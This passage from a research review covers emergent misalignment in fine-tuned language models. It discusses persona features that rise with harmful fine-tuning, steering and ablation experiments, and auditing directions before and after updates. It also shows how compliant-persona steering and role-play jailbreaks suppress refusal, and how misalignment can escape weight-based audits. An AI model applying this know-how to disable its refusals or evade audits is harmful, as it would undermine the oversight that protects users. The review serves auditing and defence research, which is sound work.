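Between 7 and 27 percent of the features shifted at all, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. With dictionaries of at least 131,000 features, even 7 percent is more than 9,000 features. The percentage probably depends more on the prompts than on the training, because a feature that is inactive on all 44 prompts in both models has a shift of exactly zero, while almost any active feature will shift a little. The concentration of the total shift in a few features is more informative, though a few very active features could account for most of it without having much effect on behaviour.

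Most of the 200 features that changed most had no evident connection to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while those for refusal, empathetic language, responding to a crisis and the assistant's identity fell. Refusal and persona features therefore changed in the same fine-tunes, and GPT-4o's toxic persona and assistant features have clear counterparts in these models.

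Vetter and colleagues chose 25 to 39 features per model to steer with, based on the features' descriptions. Steering with about 20 percent of these caused misalignment in the harmless fine-tunes. For each model, the table lists the strongest feature they report that kept incoherent answers to at most 10 percent, next to the highest misalignment rate from fine-tuning alone.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered | Misaligned after fine-tuning |
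|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive views on gender | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% |

Steering can push a model further along a direction than training did. The 62 percent is therefore evidence that the jailbreak persona direction has a strong effect, but it doesn't mean the direction explains more than all of the misalignment from fine-tuning.

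Vetter and colleagues also steered with random features from the 200 that had risen most, a control that Wang and colleagues didn't report. In the three models with published averages, the highest coherent misalignment rate averaged at most 0.2 percent for random features and 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen ones. Strong steering alone therefore isn't enough to make these models malicious. How far a feature had shifted was unrelated to how well it steered.

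Subtracting features reduced misalignment in the harmful fine-tunes, but how much misalignment a feature caused when added didn't predict how much subtracting it would remove. In Gemma 3, subtracting the jailbreak persona cut the misalignment rate from 35 to 5 percent in the medical model, but only from 25 to 16 percent in the legal one. A feature for science-fiction stories about AI caused just 4 percent misalignment when added, yet subtracting it worked better than subtracting the jailbreak persona in both models. This is hard to reconcile with a single shared cause. Raising the suppressed features also worked well, and raising an assistant-identity feature in Llama cut medical misalignment from 23 to 2 percent.

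### Where the features come from

If these features existed before fine-tuning, the model must have learned them in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activate each of 23 features that cause misalignment, to find out what kind of text the features represent. The top documents repeatedly featured villains, domination and coercive control. The sarcasm features activated on mockery of almost any topic. The models' real pretraining data is secret, so the rankings show what sort of text activates the features but not which documents the models learned them from.

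The researchers then fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 documents. This raised 21 of the 23 features, eight of them by amounts in the range of the 200 largest rises. Yet the human-written documents didn't reliably cause coherent misalignment. Even after a language model cleaned them up and paired them with questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that was incoherent 32 percent of the time.

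An auditor can therefore see a persona feature become more active without the behaviour that usually goes with it. One possible reason is that the model had learned to write like a web page, where such features are often active, without adopting the character as its own.

Training on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents did cause misalignment. Up to 10.4 percent of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned when the documents had been selected using its own jailbreak persona feature. Pairs based on random documents gave 4 percent at the same learning rate. Across the four comparisons on the two Gemma models, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected documents. Each rate came from one training run and eight questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing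 character to the assistant role instead of creating a new one.

A rival explanation, which doesn't require personas, is that feature directions overlap, so strengthening a feature for bad advice could also strengthen a neighbouring one for toxic speech. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) found that features tied to harmful fine-tuning data lie closer to toxic features than those tied to other data. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features cut misalignment by 34.5 percent. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that nobody measured the training gradients that are supposed to spread from one feature to the next.

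#10 helps GPT-4o predict bad advice, but this fits both explanations. If the directions overlap, adding #10 also adds some of the bad-advice feature, which alone would improve the predictions. Under both explanations, toxic features should rise after training on bad advice, so measuring them could be useful whichever is right.

### Finding the feature without knowing the fault

Wang and colleagues ranked features on prompts already known to expose the misbehaviour. They then repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each training set, because an auditor facing an unknown fault would not have prompts known to expose it. The table shows where the ten features ranked in this second test.

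| Feature | Rank on training data alone |
|---|---|
| #10 toxic persona | 58 |
| #89 sarcastic advice | 73 |
| #31 sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| #55 sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #340 "what not to do" | 795 |
| #274 conflict in fiction | outside the top 1,000 |
| #401 mixed fiction and narration | 573 |
| #249 understatement | 322 |
| #269 scathing reviews | 316 |
| #573 first-person narrative | outside the top 1,000 |

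Four of the ten features, including the most powerful one, ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. A person could read the descriptions of 100 features in a day and would surely notice "toxic persona". However, the ranks are averaged over nine harmful datasets, and an auditor usually has only one update to examine.

The next step, finding which of the 1,000 candidates mattered, was harder because it depended on knowing what misbehaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues steered with each candidate and measured misalignment. They acknowledge that they don't know how well this step would work without such a test. Results on open models suggest that descriptions can narrow the search, since features chosen by description did much better than random ones. But about 80 percent of the chosen features did not cause misalignment, even though the human readers who picked them knew that the fault was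 malice.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy. The training was brief and the data narrow. They also already knew about the misbehaviour, a grading model could detect it easily, it appeared without extensive sampling, and a set of prompts for it already existed.

Compared with this brief, narrow training, a full post-training update might change thousands more features for tone, format and new skills. A toxic persona feature that ranks 58th after a narrow fine-tune could therefore rank far lower after a full update, even if it rose by the same amount. That would make it much harder to discover, but not to monitor. A developer who had already identified the feature could measure it directly after each update, whatever its rank, and would mainly need to know how much it changes in harmless updates.

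The repair that Wang and colleagues propose may be easier to apply than to verify. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. They tested this on only one misaligned model. The version repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the version repaired with secure code. Its reading on #10 fell but stayed above the original level, even though its answers to the 44 prompts looked almost normal.

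## Misalignment directions shared by differently trained open models

The activation of OpenAI's feature #10 rose in every misaligned copy of GPT-4o, whether trained on bad advice or insecure code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a similar common factor in open models without using a feature dictionary. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned copies of one chat model on different sets of bad advice and computed a direction for each copy as a difference in means of its activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reviews their results and reports cosine similarities above 0.8 between the copies' directions in all but four layers.

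Ablating the direction also undid most of the misalignment. One copy gave misaligned answers 17 percent of the time. Ablating its layer 24 direction from every layer cut this to 0.25 percent, and ablating it from layer 24 alone cut it to 4 percent. Ablating the same direction reduced misalignment by 90 and 78 percent in copies with other training data and other adapter settings.

These results are good evidence that a shared direction is necessary for misaligned behavior in models that are already misaligned. They don't show that misalignment is one-dimensional, and Soligo and colleagues warn against that reading. All the copies also started from the same chat model, so they may share directions because they inherited them from it.

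### Why training finds the general solution

Each dataset contained bad advice on a single topic, so a copy could have learned to give bad advice only on that topic. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is much easier to reach. They base this on measures of efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

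A small example shows why a general solution can be more efficient. A rank-1 LoRA adapter adds $(a\cdot h)\,b$ to the output. If $b$ is a direction for reckless advice, then $a\cdot h$ is how strongly the adapter pushes towards recklessness. Suppose the activation $h$ is $(2,1)$ for medical questions and $(2,0)$ for all other questions, where the first entry marks a question and the second marks medicine.

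Suppose training on bad medical advice requires a push of 2 on medical questions. The vector $a=(0,2)$ provides this push without affecting other questions. The vector $a=(0.8,0.4)$ also provides it and is less than half as long, but it pushes every other question by 1.6, which is 80 percent of the medical push. If training starts from $a=(0,0)$ and uses only medical questions, each step changes $a$ along $(2,1)$, so training ends at $(0.8,0.4)$. The bad advice spreads because medical questions have much in common with other questions and nothing in the data penalises the spread.

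Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing how the size of the updates rose and fell during training could lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different schedules and looked for a run that had learned the training data at least as well as another run but was clearly better aligned on other questions. The largest advantage they found was small, and it shrank as they sampled more evaluation answers, which suggests it was mostly noise.

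This only weakly supports the general-solution account. In the example, changing the step size wouldn't help either, because every step still points along $(2,1)$. A narrow solution could therefore exist even though no schedule found it. Training on harmless answers to other questions as well would be a more direct way to look for one, because it penalises spread to those questions.

Another of their measurements fits the example better. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts in similar directions. At the last prompt token, these shifts were more similar where the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before training.

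### Directions that don't transfer

If shared features spread the misalignment, prompts that resemble the training data should be affected most. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 combinations of chat models and harmful datasets. Within each original model, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models' answers.

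The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and used the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer.

They then compared misalignment directions from models with more varied training data. Some of the datasets had the same content in a different format. In the code version of the medical data, for instance, a function outputs the bad advice.

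| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

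The high cosines that Soligo and colleagues reported recur here only between datasets in a conversational format. Rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46. Changing a dataset's format, in either direction, also cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

Ablating a direction derived from a different dataset can make a model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. Overlap between the two directions can't explain the rise, because they are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.04. The insecure-code direction may contain something that was suppressing misalignment, or removing it may disrupt the model in a general way. Ablating a random direction would help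 distinguish these explanations.

Li and colleagues conclude that a direction common to all emergent misalignment may not exist, but their cosines don't rule one out. A difference in means combines every difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Suppose the first entry of a direction represents a malicious persona and the second represents code format. If the advice-trained model gives $(3,0)$ and the code-trained model gives $(1,5)$, both directions contain the persona, yet their cosine is only 0.20. Noise in the code-trained model's estimate would also lower the cosine. A common component would also make it easier to explain why feature #10 rises after either kind of training.

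They also argue against the persona explanation. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the malice of the answers was, on average, almost uncorrelated with distance from the training data (−0.08, although it was −0.66 in Olmo). After fine-tuning on insecure code, the correlation on the same prompts was −0.75. This is a good argument against a persona that is equally active everywhere. But in the adapter example, fine-tuning pushes every question along a single reckless-advice direction, and more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. This change of persona would produce the same correlation.

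Either way, the low cosines are a problem for auditors, because a direction computed from a model trained on bad advice could give a low reading on a model that became misaligned through training on code.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

All of these directions came from models that were already misaligned. An auditor would prefer a direction that can be computed before an update, from the old model alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a way to obtain one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per activation. It covers four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), with 12 questions in each:

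1. Have the model answer each question under a neutral instruction.
2. Run the model on that answer twice. One instruction describes the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance, and the other as someone who gives carefully cautious guidance.
3. Average the activations over the answer's tokens in each run, and subtract the cautious average from the reckless one. The answer is identical in both runs, so the difference reflects the description of the writer.
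4. Collect the differences from 24 middle layers, which gives 288 vectors per domain, and keep their four main directions.

The four directions span a subspace, which contains every vector that can be built from them. The experimenter chose the number four in advance, so it doesn't measure how many directions the persona requires. The "stable rank" of the differences is more informative. It is their total squared length divided by the part along the strongest direction, and it was between 2.0 and 2.3. The strongest direction therefore accounts for 43 to 50 percent of the total.

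The subspaces from the four domains overlap substantially. On a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones, the average overlap is 0.513, which is 657 times what random subspaces would give. Random subspaces are a weak baseline, though, because almost any meaningful contrast would overlap far more than they do. A contrast between subjects, built in the same way, gives 0.455, and one between writing styles gives 0.801.

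Pooled over the four domains, the persona subspace overlaps little with the style subspace (0.18) and the topic subspace (0.10), which is a better reason to treat it as distinct. It is less distinct from the Assistant Axis, with an average cosine of 0.565.

### Adding and removing the subspace

For the interventions, the experimenter computed a separate four-direction subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Adding only each subspace's leading direction at its layer made the original model give some malicious answers. As the added vector grew from 10 to 30 percent of a typical activation's length, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction at the same strengths caused no misalignment. At 50 percent, hardly any answers were coherent.

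Ordinary fine-tuning on risky financial advice made 27.7 percent of a model's answers misaligned. One direction per layer is enough to cause more misalignment than this fine-tuning did.

In the main test of necessity, the experimenter projected all four directions out of the activations at the three layers throughout the fine-tune, then switched the projection off and tested the resulting model normally. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to 0.0 percent, across 2,100 answers from three training runs. The result was the same when the removed subspace excluded its overlap with the Assistant Axis. Removing a random four-direction subspace instead left the rate at 27.5 percent.

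However, the model also failed to learn the task. With the projection, none of its answers to financial questions were the bad advice it had trained on, compared with 90 percent without it. The paper acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

Switching the projection off before testing allows another explanation. Suppose a model gives bad advice whenever its recklessness exceeds its caution, and caution lies in the subspace. The original model has a caution of 4 and a recklessness of 0. Removing the subspace lowers caution to 0, so training only has to raise recklessness to 1 to produce bad advice. Once the projection is off, caution returns to 4, and the model answers every question carefully, including financial ones, even though training made it more reckless. Testing the trained model with the projection still on would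 distinguish this from learning nothing, but the paper's list of experiments doesn't include one.

The random control is also weak, because four random directions out of 5,120 hold less than 0.1 percent of an ordinary activation's squared length, while the persona subspace holds much more. The control therefore can't show whether the effect is specific to the persona or would follow from removing any four heavily used directions.

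A related experiment partly addresses the first concern. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* removed a persona direction throughout a LoRA fine-tune and reduced misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Removing a random direction only reduced it to 4.4 percent. The effect is smaller and the rates are low, but here the model still learned the intended coding skill.

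Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned had much less effect. In a published model trained on bad advice, it reduced misaligned answers from 27.9 to 17.7 percent, while removing a random subspace made no real difference. Soligo and colleagues had eliminated nearly all misalignment by removing one direction, but they computed it from a misaligned model and removed it at every layer. This experiment used a subspace from the original model and removed it at only three layers. Either difference could explain why the effect was smaller. The direction an auditor can compute before an update may therefore capture only part of the misalignment that the update causes.

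### Reading a change in activations that is missing from the weights

The experimenter also tried to keep the weight changes from writing to the same subspace. This version trained LoRA adapters only on the matrices that write into the model's running activation, and at every step the experimenter removed the part of the update that would write directly into the persona subspace. This filter barely changed misalignment (26.6 percent with it, 26.7 percent without) or how well the model learned to give bad financial advice (82 percent of answers with it, 80 percent without).

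Training can change a model's activations along a direction even when the weight update has no component along it. Suppose one layer outputs the activation $(x,y)$, where $y$ is the component along the persona direction, and the next layer, which training doesn't change, adds $x$ to $y$. If a filter prevents training from changing $y$ in the first layer, training can raise $x$ by 3 instead, and the next layer then raises $y$ by 3. An auditor would see the full change in the activations after the second layer but miss it when looking for the persona direction in the weight update.

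The result is less surprising because the filter removed at most 12 of 5,120 possible output directions. In three published misaligned models, the persona component made up only 0.3 percent of the weight change, so there was little to remove. The two versions of the experiment also trained different sets of matrices, so they are not exact counterparts.

Writing directly into the subspace can cause some misalignment, but training can produce misalignment without doing so. When the experimenter kept only the part of each update that the filter had removed, 11.5 percent of answers were still misaligned.

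Soligo and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a rank-1 adapter. The vector the adapter wrote was nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with a cosine of only 0.04. Random directions in a space of this size typically have cosines of about 0.014. Yet the downstream effects of the two vectors converged to a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40, as one would expect if later layers turn one into the other.

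For the same reason, editing the weights after training is an unreliable repair. The experimenter removed the persona subspace from the matrices that write into the activations, then added the persona direction back to the activations. The edited model began to favour malicious answers when the direction was added at the same strength as in the unedited model. When the experimenter extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97 percent of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to remove.

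### Shared attention heads

Models that share a direction might still produce it with different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compared the attention heads of three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

For each fine-tuned model, the researchers computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied the output of each attention head before layer 23, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original model. They ranked these 368 heads by how much closer each copied output moved the layer 23 activation to the misalignment direction. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head appearing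 in all three top fives would be about one in a thousand.

But the rankings would probably be related even if misalignment played no role. The three models started from the same weights, and some heads may have a large influence on layer 23 after any fine-tune. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from the same answers, which the medical model had written. A ranking for a harmless fine-tune would show how much of the agreement is specific to misalignment.

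The heads affect behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model was writing.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and each figure in the last column is an average over ten random sets. Replacing the top five heads didn't make the answers less coherent. It worked least well in the medical model. Copying that model's top five heads together into the original model also produced less of the movement towards the misalignment direction, about 22 percent, compared with 48 percent for finance and 52 percent for sports.

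Haseeb and Tahir then reset the three shared heads in one fine-tuned model, substituted the outputs of the same heads from another, and measured how much of the first model's preference for malicious answers returned. On average, the other model's heads restored between 59 and 119 percent of what the model's own heads contributed. The heads seem to function similarly in all three models, at least when the models score answers that someone else wrote.

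These experiments support a shared mechanism, but a substantial part of the misalignment remained after the replacement, especially in the medical model. The generation test used only nine prompts with 16 answers each, and each dataset had one training run. All three datasets contained advice, so it's unclear whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

### What harmless training moves as well

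A direction is a useful warning sign only if harmless updates move the model little along it. The persona-subspace experiments give reason to doubt that some measurements that look closely related to misalignment meet this condition. In one experiment, the experimenter computed the first training step on several datasets and measured how strongly each step pushed the model towards malicious answers to unrelated questions. The step for insecure code pushed slightly harder than the step for the same code with an educational framing, but the step for ordinary, harmless chat pushed harder than either.

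The same problem appeared after full fine-tuning on mixtures of data from four domains. Harmful data raised the log-probability of a fixed set of malicious answers by 128.2 on average, and harmless data raised it by 115.2. Yet 26.9 percent of the answers written by the model trained on harmful data were misaligned, compared with 1.0 percent for the model trained on harmless data. Most of the rise in log-probability was therefore unrelated to misaligned behaviour, but without the harmless mixture for comparison it would have looked like a strong sign of misalignment.

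Preliminary measurements posted online in August 2026 show the same pattern in persona vectors. The comparison was between chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and misaligned fine-tunes of them, using between 48 and 200 roles per family. After fine-tuning, all the roles moved in broadly the same direction, and a single shift captured most of the movement. But the shift also appeared in a fine-tuned model that remained harmless and coherent, so it fails the fourth test. Steering against the shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama. Steering against a direction can therefore reduce misalignment even if movement along that direction doesn't indicate misalignment.

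Misalignment instead tracked how much further the assistant had moved than the other roles. Suppose the assistant, a jester and a ghost start at 10, 2 and 1 on the Assistant Axis, and fine-tuning moves them to 4, 0 and −1. The assistant has moved by −6 and the typical role by −2, so the assistant's excess is −4. If all three had moved by −2, the assistant's reading would still have fallen, but its excess would be zero. In all the families measured, fine-tuned models with a more negative excess gave misaligned answers more often.

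Once the shared shift was subtracted, the largest remaining component accounted for 17 to 54 percent of the remaining squared movement, compared with 1 to 3 percent expected by chance. Fine-tuning therefore moved the roles along at least one other direction. The assistant's separate movement would have to be part of this remainder, but the measurements don't establish that it lies along the largest component.

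Each family had only three to five fine-tuned models. With three, a random order would match the predicted one one time in six. Recomputing the excess with random halves of the roles almost never changed the direction of the relationship, but this tests whether the result depends on the choice of roles and doesn't make up for the small number of models. Only the Qwen family had enough models for a meaningful significance test.

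There were also only two control models, one harmless and coherent, the other incoherent but not malicious. The Assistant Axis rotated as far in the incoherent model as in misaligned models, so a large rotation may indicate any kind of malfunction. A full post-training update would probably also shift many characters together, since it changes tone and format everywhere. Before treating the assistant's excess shift over other characters as a warning sign, a developer would need to know its usual size after harmless updates of that scale, which nobody has yet measured.

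## How refusal depends on the model's persona

When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned open models on harmful advice, refusal features fell and features for malicious characters rose in the same models. The training may have caused each change separately, or one may have led to the other. If a model's character determines whether an internal refusal signal leads to a refusal, an auditor could find the signal intact in a model that no longer refuses.

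*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found an early hint that refusal depends on persona in Llama 2 13B. Steering the model's representation of the user raised the share of harmful queries it answered from 39 percent to as much as 52 percent, while steering directly against refusal raised it only to about 42 percent. However, the more effective method changed the model's representation of the user, not its own persona.

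### Steering towards a compliant character

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered the models' own character in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to answer everything fully with instructions to withhold information. They added this direction at one fairly late layer while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also added the refusal direction or removed a direction at another layer. The table shows the percentage of requests the models refused.

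| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Compliant steering only | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Steering, refusal direction added six layers earlier | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Steering, refusal direction added two layers later | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Steering, persona direction removed two layers earlier | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Steering, persona direction removed at the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Steering, persona direction removed two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
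| Steering, persona direction removed four layers later | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Steering, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6 | 32.3 |

A model's layers run in order, so a vector added at a late layer can't change what earlier layers computed from the request. Those layers presumably produced their usual refusal signal, and the steering kept it from affecting the answer. This would explain why the refusal direction helped when Zhong and Li added it after the steering layer but not before. They conclude that the model still computes refusal, but the compliant persona stops the model from expressing it.

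The experiment's design partly determined this location, because Zhong and Li steered only at a late layer and so couldn't have found an effect on earlier ones. A character that comes from a prompt or from training could act anywhere in the model.

Two of the removal results are almost guaranteed by the setup, because removing the persona direction at the steering layer undoes the steering, and removing it earlier leaves the later steering in place. The removals two and four layers after the steering layer are more informative. Refusal recovered less when the removal came later, as expected if the layers in between had already used the persona signal. The random direction is again a weak control, because removing it leaves the added vector almost intact.

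The failure of the early refusal signal is harder to interpret. Zhong and Li counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't". In Llama, adding the refusal direction early produced almost none of these phrases, but it also cut the average score for leaked harmful information from 0.61 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 3. The model had stopped giving harmful information, even though it rarely used the stock phrases. Early addition also reduced the recovery from removing the persona two layers later, from 85.9 to 31.9 percent. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may itself cause a failure, and they base their main claim on the removals.

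When refusals fell, harmful answers didn't always replace them. Under compliant steering, 42 percent of Llama's answers counted as harmful, and 56 percent were neither harmful nor refusals. Zhong and Li call the second group "degenerate" and describe it as mostly incoherent or off-topic. But 26 percent of Qwen's answers without steering were also in this group, so it probably includes some sensible, harmless answers.

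The compliant direction also may not represent a character. The instructions on one side of the contrast told the model to refuse, so the direction may be another refusal direction with its sign reversed. Zhong and Li computed directions for eight other traits, including evil, but used only the compliant one in their refusal experiments.

### Other evidence for a late stage

Changes in late layers can affect the form of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing a group of safety-related features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B turned first-person refusals into third-person warnings about the danger of the request.

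A role set by a prompt can also weaken refusal after the model has recognised a request as harmful. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. When role-play overcame refusal, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two remained strong at the request but weakened where the answer began. By contrast, persuasive prompts sometimes make the model represent a harmful request as harmless, according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025).

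### Why a right angle doesn't make two directions independent

The compliant and refusal directions are close to perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. At a single layer, perpendicular directions don't interfere. If $r\cdot v=0$, removing the unit vector $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves the reading on $r$ unchanged:

$$r\cdot\big(x-(v\cdot x)\,v\big)=r\cdot x$$

But a later layer can combine the two readings. Suppose an activation's first entry is its refusal reading and its second is its compliance reading. The later layer multiplies the refusal reading by one minus the compliance reading, and the model refuses if the result exceeds 2.

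| Case | Refusal reading before | Compliance reading | Refusal reading after | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Compliant steering | 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | No |
| Steering, 4 added to refusal before the multiplication | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| Steering, 4 added to refusal after the multiplication | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Steering, compliance removed before the multiplication | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

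This is roughly the pattern in Llama. When the compliance reading is high, the multiplication shrinks any refusal signal added before it, but not one added afterwards.

A simpler possibility is that the persona vector cancels some of the refusal signal. Zhong and Li reject this because the cosines are far from −1, but cancellation also depends on the added vector's length. A vector of length 15 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the refusal reading by 2.7. Whether that is enough to stop a refusal depends on the model's usual readings, which Zhong and Li don't report. If the later layer subtracted 3.6 from the refusal signal instead of multiplying it as a gate would, adding 4 before that layer would restore refusal as well as adding 4 after it. The main evidence for a gate over plain cancellation is therefore the early-addition test, which is the least clear of their results.

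Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter condition than a right angle. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos(x^{(l)},\lambda)=\cos(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)},\lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(x^{(l)},\mu)=\cos(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)},\mu)$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ after the experimenter removes $\mu$ at that layer and all earlier ones. In the example, steering gives the later activation $(0.4,0.9)$, whose cosine with the refusal direction is 0.41. Removing compliance gives $(4,0)$ and a cosine of 1, so the two directions are not representationally independent even though they are perpendicular.

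Real refusal directions behave similarly. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference in means, then removed each direction separately on 128 harmful requests. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. When they penalised such effects during the search, they found several directions in Gemma 2 2B that barely influenced one another. Removing at least four of these together overcame refusal more often than removing the usual direction. Removing several differences in means from different layers did not produce this improvement, so the independent directions probably affect different parts of refusal.

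An auditor still can't use the condition to determine exactly how many controls a model has. The search penalised interactions only in the first 90 percent of layers, so the last layers could combine two signals that had stayed separate until then. Wollschläger and colleagues also tested refusal directions only against one another, and nobody seems to have applied the condition to a persona direction and a refusal direction.

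### Signs that refusal and persona come apart

Wang and colleagues showed with a helpful-only GPT-4o that narrow training can make a model malicious even if it never learned to refuse. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the standard version, though the helpful-only version still refused in some domains. A model therefore doesn't have to lose refusal to become malicious, but its refusal may still depend on its character. In the example, the compliance reading can change even if the refusal reading is zero.

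Lu and colleagues found that steering models back towards the Assistant along the Assistant Axis produced only slightly more refusals, and only in some models. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism against businesses before steering and boycotts afterwards. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a persona can switch refusal off. If persona jailbreaks worked that way, steering back towards the Assistant should restore refusals.

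These results don't contradict Zhong and Li's, because the two experiments used different steering directions. The cosine similarity between the compliant direction and the Assistant Axis was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Some changes of character may suppress refusal while others change the answer the model gives when it doesn't refuse, in which case a single persona reading wouldn't cover both.

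A defence against role-play attacks gives more direct evidence for two interacting controls. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that attacks on Falcon-Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, succeeded 79.5 percent of the time when the defence only suppressed the persona direction, 38.0 percent when it only strengthened refusal, and 17.5 percent when it did both. Suppressing the persona direction barely helped on its own, but it more than halved the attack success rate when refusal was also strengthened. The combination was less effective in Mistral 7B, a transformer, where it lowered the success rate from 86 to 51 percent.

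### What the refusal direction misses after an update

Steering experiments don't show whether ordinary training causes the same mismatch between a refusal signal and behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning finished chat models. They trained LoRA adapters on code generation, German summarisation and science questions, one task after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples and trained the model to imitate the example answers, match the original model's outputs, or do both.

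The table shows averages over three task orders for Mistral 7B. "Length" is the length of the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests.

| Training | Cosine with original direction | Length | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 2.89 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks, imitating safety examples | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
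| Tasks, matching original outputs | 0.976 | 2.92 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Tasks, both safety objectives | 0.960 | 2.85 | 7.1% | 60.5% |

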